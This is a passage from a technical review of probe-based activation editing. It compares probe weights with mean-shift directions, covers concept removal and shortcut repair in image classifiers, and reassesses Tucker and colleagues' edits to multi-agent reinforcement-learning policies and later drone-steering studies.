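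The average shift from the scenes without a car to the scenes with one is (1, 0). Adding it to the bright empty road gives (6, 5), the activation for a bright road with a car. The smallest shift along the probe's weights gives (5.5, 4.5), which no scene produces. The probe classifies this activation as "car near", and later layers that also subtract neuron 2 from neuron 1 would do the same. But if any later layer uses neuron 2 to control the headlights, the edit gives that layer the input for a slightly darker day.

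Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, studied this problem in image classifiers. A probe predicts the label from the activations. They reversed the regression and predicted each neuron's value from the label, which gives a direction they call a pattern. For a yes-or-no label, the pattern is the average activation with the property minus the average without it. Noise unrelated to the label has the same average in both groups, so it cancels. They also calculated the angle between the probe's weights and the pattern for two neurons, where only neuron 1 carries the property. If the same noise adds a variance of 0.5 to both neurons, and each also has private noise with a variance of 0.1, the best weights are proportional to (1, −0.83), which is 40 degrees away from the true direction, (1, 0). If the neurons share no noise, the weights and the pattern point the same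 way.

A probe's weights also depend on the units of the activations. Multiplying a neuron's values by 1,000 would make logistic regression without a weight penalty divide that neuron's weight by 1,000 to keep the scores the same, while the shift between the groups would grow 1,000-fold. Many researchers therefore rescale every neuron to the same spread before training. They can then convert the direction back in two ways. Dividing each weight by the neuron's original spread gives the gradient of the score in the original units, while multiplying by it gives the movement that matches a step along the weights in the rescaled units. These two vectors can be very different.

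Pahde and colleagues tested the patterns on real classifiers by comparing them with the true direction of a property. To find that direction, they made pairs of images that differed in only one respect, such as a timestamp printed on a photograph of a skin lesion, and took the difference between the two activations. On three datasets, and at all 13 convolutional layers of the standard classifier VGG16, the pattern was closer to the true direction than the probe's weights were, while the weights were better at separating the images.

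They then trained the classifiers further with a penalty for sensitivity to the direction, to stop them relying on the timestamp. In VGG16, the timestamp region's share of the decision fell from 62% to 26% with the pattern, but only to between 54% and 60% with four kinds of probe weights. In a second classifier, ResNet18, the share barely changed with any direction, and the pattern lowered accuracy on clean images from 84% to 76%. These corrections retrained the network, so they are only indirect evidence about edits to a frozen one. Pahde and colleagues do recommend probe weights for detecting a property.

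The same mismatch can make projection harmful. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe trained to leave the widest possible gap between the two groups can put weight on unrelated features, even when the property's own features would give perfect accuracy. If an unrelated feature helps separate the few examples nearest the boundary, giving it some weight widens the gap.

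Kumar and colleagues give the example of a network with one neuron for a person's profession and another for gender. With made-up numbers, two people with the same profession might have the activations (1, 3) and (1, −3), and a gender probe might have the weights (1, 2), tilted slightly towards profession. Projecting out the probe's direction turns the activations into (−0.4, 0.2) and (2, −1). A classifier that reads only the sign of the profession neuron would put both people in the same profession before the projection and in different professions after it. In their experiments on text classifiers, projection destroyed more of the useful features as the removed property and the task became more correlated, until the classifier was guessing at random.

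The most direct comparison of the two directions comes from Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. In the ideal case where the noise has the same bell-shaped distribution in both groups, the best separating weights are

*w* = Σ⁻¹ Δ*μ*

where Δ*μ* is the shift between the group averages and Σ is a table of how much each neuron varies within a group and which neurons vary together. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ corrects the shift for the noise. By applying more or less of this correction, Sadeghi and Becker produced a series of directions running from a probe to the plain shift. They tested the series in three language models and compared all directions at a strength that disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text equally.

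The best probes ranked 96% to 98% of pairs correctly, compared with 60% to 89% for the plain shift. But when used to make answers more truthful, the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the plain shift's effect. For making text more positive, the best probe did about as well as the plain shift, and a direction between the two did 27% to 56% better. This gain disappeared in two of the three models when the texts used for probing and editing matched. For both truthfulness and positivity, the best direction for editing was closer to the plain shift than the best probe was. The probes were calculated from a formula rather than trained, and the evidence comes from language models, but the argument about shared noise applies to any network.

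The plain shift also has a weakness. It depends only on the two group averages, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes, so it includes anything that differs between the groups on average. Suppose three-quarters of the scenes with cars are bright, but only a quarter of those without. The averages in the sunlight example become (4.75, 3.75) with cars and (1.25, 1.25) without, so the shift is (3.5, 2.5), which is mostly sunlight. The probe's weights (2, −2) still separate the scenes perfectly.

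Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, found overlaps of this kind in classifiers of celebrity portraits, where beards and neckties often occur together. An edit meant to add a necktie can also add a mustache. They fitted the directions for all the labelled properties together, penalising any overlap. The directions became almost perpendicular and still separated the images nearly as well. This method requires labels for the neighbouring properties and assumes that their directions should be perpendicular. In a driving agent, removing the overlap between "a car is near" and "about to brake" could remove the part of the direction that makes the edit work.

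Sometimes no choice of direction helps. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a small language model on a number puzzle in which it writes out its moves and can backtrack from dead ends. By the end of an attempt, linear probes could predict whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of about 0.94. They then edited the activations along the probe weights, along the shift between correct and incorrect attempts, and along a vector optimised directly to make correct answers more likely. In one comparison on 256 test problems, editing along the shift corrected five wrong answers and spoiled four right ones. The optimised vector corrected five and spoiled three, and probe weights applied throughout the model's attention components corrected three and spoiled seven.

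The edits did change the length of the attempts and the amount of backtracking. One likely reason they still failed is that "this attempt is going well" doesn't specify the next move. Later layers can act on the fact that a car is near, but success depends on many decisions, each based on the numbers in that particular puzzle.

### Linear and multi-layer probes

A linear probe gives the same edit direction for every activation, which is a limitation if a network encodes a property nonlinearly. Suppose a property is present when exactly one of two neurons is active, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) have it while (0, 0) and (1, 1) don't. No linear probe can separate the two groups. The edit that adds the property also depends on the starting point, since (0, 0) needs an increase in one neuron and (1, 1) needs a decrease. A multi-layer probe can learn to separate the groups, and its gradient points in different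 directions at different activations.

There is some evidence that this flexibility helps. In the 2021 study of BERT, Tucker and colleagues found that edits from multi-layer probes shifted the model's choice of words more consistently than edits from a linear probe of the same kind. In the 2022 experiments, two-layer probes beat linear ones on the image classifier, three-layer probes gained less, and the driving agent did equally well with two layers or three. Canby and colleagues found that edits from multi-layer probes were more reliable in BERT's early and middle layers and edits from linear probes were more reliable in the later ones, though no method was reliable at every layer.

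The flexibility also creates more ways for an edit to satisfy the probe without affecting anything the later layers use. The same kind of gradient search produces adversarial images, in which changes too small for a person to notice make a classifier give the wrong answer. Canby and colleagues limited this problem by capping how far each number in the activation could move from its original value. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* adds that edits from such probes have fewer theoretical guarantees against damage to other properties. A researcher can test for both problems with Canby and colleagues' second set of probes, since an edit that has only fooled one probe is less likely to fool another trained on different data.

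Multi-layer probes also have practical drawbacks. Many use hidden units that output zero for any negative input. If an activation leaves all of these units at zero, the gradient is zero too, and the edit never starts. There is also no formula for the smallest shift, so the researcher has to search for it step by step. The extra computation hardly matters for one image, but an agent may need a new edit at every moment.

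## Editing image classifiers

Probe directions were first used in image classification to explain a classifier's answers. Kim and colleagues called their stripes-and-zebras method TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. A concept activation vector is the probe's direction for a property. A picture's sensitivity to stripes is the rate at which its zebra score rises along that direction. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures with a positive sensitivity, so it ignores the size of each sensitivity. If four pictures have sensitivities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and −2, the score is 75%, although stripes lower the zebra score on average. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a variant that averages the sensitivities, which would give −0.4 here, and compares the result with that for random images.

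Kim and colleagues designed TCAV to let an analyst ask about a network in everyday terms, including terms nobody had thought of when training it. They tested it on standard image classifiers and a medical one, and suggested it could also help detect adversarial images and help people learn from networks that outperform them. Tucker and colleagues treat TCAV as a special case of their own method, with a linear probe and tiny steps. But correcting a wrong answer usually takes a large change to the representation, and a sensitivity measured at the starting point may not hold that far away.

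### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Tucker and colleagues tested moving activations a long way in a small convolutional network, a common design for images in which each layer scans for local patterns. They trained it on CIFAR-10 by following an online tutorial, and it classified about half of the test images correctly. They used probes to predict from the third of its six layers whether an image showed an animal or a vehicle. At test time, they moved each image's activation until the probe gave the correct answer with near certainty, or until they reached a limit of 200, 400 or 600 steps. They repeated this with five classifiers trained from scratch and probe dropout rates from 0 to 0.9, and measured accuracy on 1,000 test images.

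Editing with every kind of probe raised accuracy, from about 51% to 53%, and more steps raised it further. With 600 steps, dropout increased the linear probe's result to 54%. Two-layer probes did better still.

These gains are hard to interpret because the edit supplied part of the correct answer. CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes, and knowing which group a picture belongs to raises the accuracy of random guessing from 10% to 20%. A fair comparison therefore has to give the same information to a simpler method. The obvious one is to choose the network's highest-scoring class within the correct group. This needs no probe or edit, and it can't make a correct answer wrong, because a correct first choice is already in that group and stays first.

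Tucker and colleagues don't report how their edits compare with simply ruling out the classes in the wrong group. Suppose, hypothetically, that the network confuses an animal with a vehicle in 100 of the 1,000 images, and that its best guess within the right group is correct in 40 of those. Ruling out classes would then raise accuracy by four percentage points, more than the linear probes did, though the true gain could be smaller. An edit at the third layer could do better than ruling out classes if the later layers used the knowledge that the image shows an animal to reinterpret an ambiguous shape and tell a deer from a horse. It could also do worse, because it changes the activations of images that the network already classified correctly.

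Chance could also account for some of a gain this small. At accuracies near 50%, the difference between two accuracies measured on separate sets of 1,000 images has a standard error of √(2 × 0.25 / 1,000), or about 2.2 percentage points, which is as large as the gain. If the five trials count as independent, the standard error falls to about 1 point. The gain from 51% to 53% is then two standard errors, and the further one-point gain from dropout is one standard error. This calculation overstates the error in one respect, because the researchers could test the same images before and after the edit, in which case only images whose result changed would matter. If the edit corrected 40 images and made 20 others wrong, the two-point gain would have a standard error of about 0.8 points. Tucker and colleagues don't give those counts. The steady rise with the number of steps suggests that the effect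 is real, though the results for different step counts and dropout rates all come from the same five classifiers.

The experiment probably shows that editing a classifier's intermediate representation can shift its output in the intended direction, but it doesn't show that editing is a good way to use the extra information. Editing is also least necessary in a classifier with known groups of classes, because the property directly rules out some answers. "A car is near" doesn't rule out actions in the same way, so an advantage for editing would be more likely to appear in an agent.

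### Removing shortcuts

In practice, probe directions in classifiers are mainly used to remove information. A classifier learns a shortcut when it relies on a feature that correlates with a label in its training data but has no real connection to it. In a standard collection of skin photographs, for example, colourful band-aids often appear beside harmless lesions and rulers beside malignant ones. A researcher can train a probe to detect rulers and project the probe's direction out of every activation, without retraining the network.

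To test this, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, planted shortcuts in the training data. They added a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, to some of the melanoma photographs, and a timestamp to some of the pictures of diseased digestive tracts. They tested each network on clean images and on images from every class with the artefact added. A network that has learned the shortcut does badly on the images with the artefact. The table gives accuracy in percent for VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches.

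| Network and edit | Skin, clean | Skin, circle added | Digestive tract, clean | Digestive tract, timestamp added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, no edit | 85 | 25 | 97 | 67 |
| VGG16, projection | 42 | 58 | 78 | 88 |
| VGG16, conditional projection | 84 | 59 | 97 | 89 |
| ResNet50, no edit | 87 | 28 | 97 | 62 |
| ResNet50, projection | 82 | 59 | 83 | 92 |
| ResNet50, conditional projection | 87 | 60 | 97 | 92 |
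| Vision transformer, no edit | 81 | 27 | 93 | 42 |
| Vision transformer, projection | 81 | 30 | 93 | 43 |
| Vision transformer, conditional projection | 81 | 30 | 93 | 42 |

In VGG16, projection more than doubled accuracy on skin images with the circle but halved it on clean ones. Pahde and colleagues write that all their methods kept accuracy on clean images high, but by their own figures plain projection did not. They do warn of such "collateral damage", which occurs when the artefact's direction also carries medically useful features.

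Conditional projection edits an activation only when some test, such as the probe's score, indicates that the artefact is present. It restored clean accuracy almost completely because it leaves most clean images alone. On images with the circle, it did no better than plain projection, and VGG16 still scored only 59%. The circle may hide part of the picture, but that can't explain the whole gap. Further training with a penalty for relying on the circle's pixels, used instead of projection, brought VGG16 to 73% on those images and 82% on clean ones.

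In the vision transformer, probes detected the circle and the timestamp almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.99, but projection raised accuracy by three points at most. The team also measured the network's sensitivity along the probe's direction with a score based on TCAV. For the timestamp, projection cut this score from 0.45 to 0.04, but accuracy on timestamped images rose only from 42% to 43%. Further training with a penalty on this sensitivity reduced it to zero for both artefacts but repaired almost nothing, presumably because the network also used the artefacts through other directions. A low sensitivity score therefore can't confirm that a repair has worked, and researchers have to check the network's answers.

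Projection doesn't always reduce accuracy. Pahde and colleagues also added a second of static to training recordings of the heart's electrical activity from patients with an enlarged left ventricle. The network then wrongly diagnosed this condition in 43% of patients without it when their test recordings contained static. Projection cut that to 2%, and accuracy on clean recordings stayed at 96%. Static probably has little in common with the signs of heart disease, which would explain why removing its direction didn't reduce accuracy.

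### Why removal can destroy useful features

Kumar and colleagues proved in 2022 that a probe can put weight on unrelated features. They also showed that when a researcher repeatedly projects out such a probe's direction, the first projection mixes the features that carry the property with those the main task needs, and later projections can't undo the mixing. Removing each new direction also tends to shorten the activation, which can shrink to zero after enough rounds, leaving the classifier with no information.

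To make the damage easy to see, the experiments on text started with classifiers that didn't use the property, because they had been trained only on examples where it had a single value. A removal method that works properly should leave such a classifier unchanged. In one task, the classifier had to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the property was the presence of words like "nobody" and "never". Whenever the property and the correct answer were correlated in the data used for removal, repeated projection eventually reduced the classifier to guessing. In two tasks on tweets, where the property was the author's gender or race, repeated projection lowered accuracy to below 60%.

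A common safeguard is to stop projecting as soon as accuracy on the main task drops. Kumar and colleagues tested this on artificial sentences, where they could change the property in the text. In one case, accuracy began to drop at the seventh round, but by then the procedure had made the classifier depend more on the property. Changing the property shifted the classifier's output probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before the removal began.

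This result also weakens the argument of *Amnesic Probing*, which treats a drop in accuracy after deleting a property as a sign that the network used it. The paper's comparison with random directions doesn't address Kumar and colleagues' objection, because a random direction in a large layer barely overlaps with the features the task needs, while the probe's direction may overlap with them a lot.

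The proof concerns activations and holds whether they come from text or images. The problem it describes arises with planted artefacts like the black circle, because the artefact appears in only one class and so correlates with the correct answer. Conditional projection limits the harm by editing fewer images. The other remedy is to use a better direction. Erogullari and colleagues, who cite the proof as evidence of collateral damage, tested their direction on a shortcut of their own.

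Researchers trained VGG16 to recognise blond hair in celebrity portraits, and put a timestamp on 40% of the portraits with blond hair and 0.5% of the others. They also added a white box to half of the timestamped pictures and a tenth of the rest. If the two hair groups were the same size, 99% of the timestamped pictures would show blond hair, against 38% of the others. The average shift between pictures with and without a timestamp would then include much of the difference between blond and other hair, as well as some of the effect of the box. Projecting out this shift therefore removes some of the information the classifier needs to recognise blond hair.

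Projecting out the ordinary timestamp direction slightly improved accuracy on timestamped pictures but considerably lowered it on clean ones. This direction was the kind of plain shift that Pahde and colleagues had recommended in their work on patterns, so avoiding probe weights didn't prevent the damage. Erogullari and colleagues then applied their overlap penalty to the directions for the timestamp, the box and 40 facial attributes. With the new timestamp direction, the network did well on both sets of pictures. The result comes from one network and one artificial shortcut. The penalty needs tuning, because when it is too strong the directions no longer identify their properties.

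### Edits that need no probe

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, corrected classifiers by changing the weights of a single layer. Their VGG16 network often failed to recognise vehicles on snowy roads. They took one picture of a police van and replaced the road with a snow texture. They then adjusted the layer's weights so that its input at the snowy road would produce the output it had given at the original road. The change to the weights has rank one, the smallest possible, and is designed to leave the layer's response to other inputs nearly unchanged.

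The network then made fewer mistakes on real photographs of several other kinds of vehicle in snow. Ordinary further training on the same single example didn't help. To look for side effects, Santurkar and colleagues checked 246 standard test images that contain snow, including ski scenes, where snow is a useful clue. Accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, or three fewer images classified correctly. They also used the method on CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, which labelled household objects "iPod" when someone attached a piece of paper with that word on it. Editing with one example corrected all of these errors.

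They also built a larger test by automatically changing the texture of objects in existing images, such as making wheels wooden. With three examples from one class, the edit often reduced errors in other classes by more than 20 percentage points. Further training corrected errors in the class used for training but typically caused more errors than it fixed in other classes. For this test, they accepted only edits that reduced overall accuracy by at most 0.25 percentage points. Studies of projection could usefully adopt the same limit.

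Kim and Do (2025), in *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing*, edited activations without training a probe. A class vector is the average last-layer activation for a class after a network is trained on a particular classification task, minus the average before that training. To make the network forget a class, they subtracted 1.5 times its vector. They edited only activations that point in roughly the same direction as the class average, to avoid disturbing other classes. On handwritten digits, accuracy on the forgotten digit fell from 99.9% to 0%, while accuracy on the others stayed at 99.7%. A random vector of the same size had no effect on the digits. On a dataset of 45 kinds of satellite scene, accuracy on the forgotten classes fell only to 28%.

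Forgetting a class raises the same question as the CIFAR-10 experiment, because a user could get the same answers by ignoring that class's score. The main comparison includes retraining and random vectors but not this simpler method. Snow is a better test, since no output class corresponds to it. Kim and Do isolated the effect of training on snow by subtracting an object's class vector from the vector for the same object in snow. Removing the resulting snow vector raised accuracy on snowy pictures from 55% to 70% in one vision transformer. Writing the edit permanently into the weights raised accuracy to 73%, while writing in a random vector cut it to 26%. The test had only seven classes with 20 images each, and results varied widely between classes.

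Kim and Do remark that concept activation vectors "describe rather than edit concepts". That fits Kim and colleagues' original use of them, but projection uses the same vectors to edit. The methods differ more importantly in how they obtain a direction. A probe learns to separate two collections of images, which may differ in many ways. Two versions of one picture, with and without snow, differ only in the snow, so nothing else can get into the edit. This advantage requires being able to produce such pairs. Neither team included a probe-based edit among its main comparisons, so their results don't measure how much better the alternatives are.

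### Edits to descriptions of driving scenes

Matched pairs can also improve a probe. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) used a driving simulator to generate street scenes that were identical except for one property, such as whether a pedestrian was present, which of a truck's blinkers was on, or whether a bicycle was heading left or right. A probe trained on such scenes can't rely on the background, which had misled the object probes that Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested. Theodoridis and colleagues trained linear probes on five small vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, and studied one of the models in two versions. They tested the probes on simulated towns that were not in the training data, and found that probes for the presence and number of pedestrians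 also worked on real photographs.

They then asked each model to describe a scene briefly, and added or subtracted the probe's weights at one layer as it wrote. In their published examples, the descriptions changed as intended. One model stopped mentioning a person crossing the road, another described two people where there was one, and a third changed its description of a truck's blinker from left to right. This experiment is closer to the case of the undetected car than the CIFAR-10 experiment is, because the edit concerned a fact about the scene and the model had to work out what to write.

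Theodoridis and colleagues conclude that the rest of each description stayed accurate, but their examples include some other changes. When the edit removed the person, a stop sign in the original description also became a yield sign, and an edit meant to turn one traffic barrel into two produced "a pair of orange traffic cones". Some of this may be ordinary variation in wording. The researchers also selected these examples as representative, so they illustrate what the edits can do better than how reliably they do it.

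Editing a pedestrian's or bicycle's direction of movement did not work. The probes had also detected this property poorly, especially from the average activation over the whole image, which the researchers used for editing. For some models, a probe could detect which way a nearby bicycle was heading when given separate averages for the left and right halves of the image. In these models, the information was spread over the positions of different parts of the bicycle, and adding the same vector at every position can't rearrange them.

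The paper also separates two reasons for a wrong answer. Sometimes the activations did not linearly encode the relevant fact, as often happened with distant objects. In other cases a probe could read the fact, but the model still answered incorrectly. In the first case, a person who reports a missed pedestrian supplies the missing information. In the second, the model already has the information, so strengthening it may not help unless the later layers can be made to use it.

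## The same procedure in agents trained by reinforcement learning

Tucker and colleagues trained agents until the agents succeeded almost every time. They then hid a fact from one agent and tried to restore it by editing that agent's activations.

### Human-assisted decision-making

The paper defines human-assisted decision-making for teams of agents that train together. Each learns a policy *π* that turns its own observation *o* into an action *a*, and all of them share a reward that depends on the true state of the world and on everyone's actions. No agent sees the whole state. After training, a person joins who sees a different part of it, *o*ₕ. The problem is to find a rule *h*, which Tucker and colleagues call a hybrid policy, that combines the person's observation with the agent's observation and policy:

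*a* = *h*(*o*ₕ, *o*, *π*)

The best rule earns the team the most reward while the other agents keep their old policies. This reverses the roles in ordinary supervisory control, where a person watches a machine and decides when to take over.

The definition does not specify the form of *h*. It could ignore the policy and let the person choose the action, or it could write the person's observation into the agent's input. Writing to the input is the obvious choice when the information has the right format, but a policy that accepts only a list of occupied grid cells cannot take a spoken warning as input. Probe-based editing could be used in such cases, but only if the policy already encodes a property that the person can judge.

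### A blind car at a junction

The road junction and the grid world with the parent and child both come from *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks* (2018), in which the cars can't see each other. In the 2022 version, each car observes its own location and which of the eight neighbouring cells contain a car. Its policy is a small feed-forward network with 128 units per layer, which chooses between "go" and "stop". All cars share the same weights. They were trained for 3,000 episodes, with up to five cars on the road at once, using REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes actions more likely when the episodes containing them earn more reward. After training, they collided less than 1% of the time.

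Tucker and colleagues put two cars on the road and blinded one by altering its observations so that no car ever appeared nearby. The two cars then avoided entering the junction at the same moment in only 86% of episodes. To correct the fault, the team edited the blind car's second-layer representation at every time step, using 50 gradient steps to bring the output of a three-layer probe for whether another car was next to the junction into line with the true state of the road. With probe dropout rates from 0 to 0.8, the median success rate of the five trained teams was always above 99%, as good as before the fault. With a dropout rate of 0.9, it was 94%.

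The improvement is too large to be chance. Over 100 episodes, a rate of 86% means 14 collisions, and the edits left one at most. (Even 100 episodes without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%, so the test can't confirm that the edited car was quite as safe as a car that sees.) The cause of the improvement is less certain. The score counts collisions, so a car that never moved would score perfectly, and Tucker and colleagues don't report how long the cars took to get through. The blind car had only two actions and usually erred by going when it should have stopped, so any disturbance that tipped it towards "stop" would have helped. The edit also acted close to the output, with only one or two layers left to turn the edited activation into an action (the main text gives the policy three layers and the appendix four). The paper doesn't include a control with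 an equally large push in a random direction, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the information about the other car.

### A lost child and a blindfolded parent

The grid world is harder, because the parent has to find the child and depends on the child's messages to do so. The two agents start on a 5 by 5 grid in which each cell has a 10% chance of holding an obstacle. The parent always sees its own location and the cells around it, and can move in four directions or stay still. The child can't move, and sees its own location only at the first step. Both agents earn a reward of 1 if the parent is at the child's location after 20 steps, and 0 otherwise. A parent that hits an obstacle is stuck for the rest of the episode.

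The agents can send each other a message at every step, using a code they developed themselves during training. Each agent is an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries two lists of numbers, the hidden state and the cell state, from one step to the next. Tucker and colleagues trained five teams until they succeeded every time. They then trained separate probes for each list, to read nearby obstacles from the parent's lists and the child's position from the child's, and edited both lists during the tests. Every test began with the parent in the lower left corner and the child in the upper right.

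In the "lost child" test, the child's observation wrongly placed it in the upper left corner, so its messages described the wrong place and the parent never found it. Editing the child's memory towards its true position raised the success rate from 0% to about 80%. The parent's activations were not edited, so it had to find the right cell by interpreting the child's changed messages. This is better evidence for the method than the junction result, because a random disturbance might make a car stop but would rarely direct the parent to one particular cell out of 25. The edit also didn't require decoding the messages, only knowing which part of the child's memory held its position. However, the test covered only one true position and one false one, so it doesn't show that the same probes could correct other mistakes about location.

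Editing for more time steps always helped. One likely reason is that the child sees its position only at the first step, so its memory is the only record after that. If an edit corrects the part of the memory that the probe reads but leaves traces of the false position elsewhere, the network may mix these back in when it updates its memory, which may make later messages wrong again. Repeating the edit would correct each message. The parent also has a memory, which may still contain the child's first message. Tucker and colleagues didn't test these explanations.

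When Tucker and colleagues edited only the first step or two, probes trained with a little dropout did worse than probes trained with none, while probes with a rate above 0.5 did better. With a rate of 0.9, the worst setting at the junction, editing the first two steps reached nearly 80%. They call the pattern surprising and leave it for future work. The dropout rate may have changed the size of the edits as well as their direction. A probe trained with heavy dropout may make less confident predictions, so the procedure may move the activation further before the probe's loss is low enough for it to stop. Measuring how far each edit moved the activations would help to separate the two effects.

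In the "blindfolded parent" test, the parent couldn't see obstacles, and about half of the episodes ended in a collision. This is roughly what one would expect if the parent blindly followed a shortest route. The route takes eight moves and crosses seven cells on the way, and the chance that all seven are clear is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. Editing the parent's memory to include the nearby obstacles reduced collisions and raised the success rate, and taking more gradient steps helped at every dropout rate. Probes with dropout rates between 0.5 and 0.8 often did better than probes without dropout. The edit gave the parent the obstacles' locations but not which way to go around them, and the parent still had to combine this information with what it had learned from the child.

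When both agents had their faults at once, editing both raised the success rate from 0% to 72%, with a dropout rate of 0.7. So edits to different facts in two agents can both work in the same episode.

### Why these tests favour the method

All three faults removed information about the current state that the policy had learned to use. Cars that ignored their neighbours would have collided, and a child that didn't report its position would have earned no reward. Training had therefore already connected this information to the right behaviour, so the edit only had to restore the information.

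The faults also produced unusually familiar observations. A blinded car receives the same observation as a car on an empty road, which it met constantly in training, and the upper left corner is an ordinary place for a child to be. So the edit moved one familiar activation towards another. A dirty camera or a sensor that returns noise could produce activations unlike any in the probe's training data, and the probe's direction might then be wrong.

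Each missing fact could also have gone into the agent's normal input. The program that supplied the facts could have filled in the hidden cells or replaced the child's false position, and the agent would then have behaved exactly as it did before the fault. Compared with this simple form of *h*, the edits at the junction were nearly perfect, but the edits for the lost child failed in about a fifth of episodes, where correct input would have succeeded every time. Editing activations becomes worthwhile when the information can't go into the input, and neither experiment tested that.

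No person took part in the experiments, although the paper presents the method as a way for people to guide agents. Software supplied the facts at the right moments and made no mistakes. It supplied them at every step at the junction, and it had to describe eight cells at a time for the blindfolded parent. A person would be slower, would sometimes be wrong, and would first have to notice the fault.

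Tucker and colleagues also tested only two- and three-layer probes at the junction, so the simplest form of the method, a linear probe, remains untested there. The networks were tiny even by 2022 standards. Most importantly, no agent worked from images. The input already listed the occupied cells, so "another car is near" was easy to work out from it. An agent that sees pixels has to learn to extract such a fact, and Allchin's experiments with hidden states show that reward alone doesn't always teach an agent to do so.

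### Follow-up work

There appears to be no published replication of either agent experiment. Tucker and colleagues posted the paper on 26 January 2022, and its public record shows no later revision. They link to anonymised code for some of the experiments and promise to release the rest on acceptance.

Mycal Tucker and Julie Shah, who also worked on that study, joined other colleagues to apply the same editing procedure to language models again in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022). They retested the version of BERT trained to answer questions, which had seemed in 2021 not to use syntax. Edits made using probes with dropout now had clear effects, and even ordinary probes did better after longer training, so the earlier negative result had come at least partly from the probes. Editing in the correct grammatical structure also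 improved the model's answers to 288 questions that depended on grammar, such as whether the cabinet or the keys were green, where the verb "was" or "were" gave the answer. The probes with the most dropout did worse when the edits were strongest, perhaps because these edits produced activations that the model never normally computes.

The team also edited two models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. No edit shifted their output probabilities by more than 1%. One model scored 99% on a set of tricky sentence pairs, and edits that supplied the correct grammar didn't significantly change that score. The same method can therefore work on one network and have almost no effect on another that started from the same weights. In the agent experiments, by contrast, the team had chosen facts that the agents could hardly succeed without.

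Real people took part in a companion study of similar tasks, *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams* (Karten, Tucker and colleagues, 2022). The study recruited 106 people online, 76 of whom completed the parent and child task properly. Each person played one role and a trained agent played the other, on a 9 by 9 grid. As the child, the person could see the true position but had to report it by choosing one of the agents' message symbols, whose meanings they learned by trial and error over 20 rounds. The agent found the child in 13.1 steps on average when nearby symbols stood for nearby places, compared with 14.5 when the symbols were arbitrary. People can therefore pass a fact to a trained agent through a channel it already uses, once they have learned its symbols. With a probe, they could give the position in ordinary terms without learning symbols, but Karten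 and colleagues didn't edit activations, so their study doesn't compare the two methods.

Another option is to build an editable layer into the agent from the start. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) shares a co-author, Katia Sycara, with the 2022 paper but doesn't cite it. Its policies contain a layer in which each number stands for a named fact, such as an opponent's position, and training penalises wrong values. In the strictest version, the action depends on these numbers alone, so correcting one always reaches the part of the network that chooses the action. A probe, by contrast, may read a copy of the fact that the later layers ignore.

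Zabounidis and colleagues trained these policies in simulation to play a game of tag, then ran them on small wheeled robots without further training. The defending team's win rate fell from 83% to 25%, because the policies' estimates of the real robots' positions and headings were wrong. When a program replaced the wrong estimates with correct values, the team won 19 of 20 games. In simulation, where the policies made few such errors, the same corrections raised the win rate only from 83% to 84%. The errors on the real robots arose naturally and were much messier than a blanked-out observation, so the result is encouraging for correcting an agent's facts in general. However, the designers had to choose the facts before training, while a probe can be added to an existing agent.

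Researchers who edit agents have mostly worked without reference to the 2022 experiments. *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), calls interpretability in the field "anecdotal" and treats steering agent teams as a future prospect. In *Latent Activation Editing*, Das, Chiu and colleagues (2025) described their work as the first to edit activations in learned robot policies. That claim is defensible because the 2022 agents were not robots, but the paper's 44 references don't include the 2022 work.

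Das and colleagues edited the activations of a policy that had learned by reinforcement learning to steer small drones around obstacles. A classifier flags activations that resemble those before a crash, and a second network replaces them with a prediction of what they would be slightly closer to the crash, so that the policy reacts earlier. On 2,600 test situations in which the original policy had crashed, total collisions fell from 5,623 to 583. The classifier decides when to edit but doesn't supply the direction of the edit, so the method is related to the 2022 one but doesn't replicate it. The reduction came from changing only the part of the layer that describes neighbours and obstacles. When Das and colleagues replaced the whole layer, including the part that describes the drone's own motion, collisions rose to 67,951.

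The closest thing to an independent test of a probe's direction in such an agent is a baseline in a later paper from the same group, *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing* (Das, Chiu and colleagues, 2026). The baseline fits a linear probe to a drone policy and uses a formula to shift the activations towards a desired value at each step. When the drones had to follow a given speed profile, it reduced the average error from 0.322 to 0.294 metres per second, but the share of drones that reached their goals safely fell from 89% to 84%. When they had to fly in a square formation, it increased the error from 0.280 to 0.315. An editing rule that the group trained by reinforcement learning cut these errors to 0.085 and 0.086.

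The probe was a baseline for a competing method, so its result may understate what a carefully tuned probe could do. The tasks also differed from those of 2022. The drones had to adopt a behaviour that their training had never rewarded, rather than receive a missing fact that their policy could already use. A probe can show how an activation encodes speed, but that doesn't give the policy a way to keep a formation.

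## What changes when the output is an action

When an edit makes a driving agent brake, it also changes the car's next observation, and so the next activation that the probe has to score. If *o* is the observation, *z* the activation, *z*′ the edited activation and *a* the action, each step of an episode runs

*o*ₜ → *z*ₜ → *z*′ₜ → *a*ₜ → *o*ₜ₊₁

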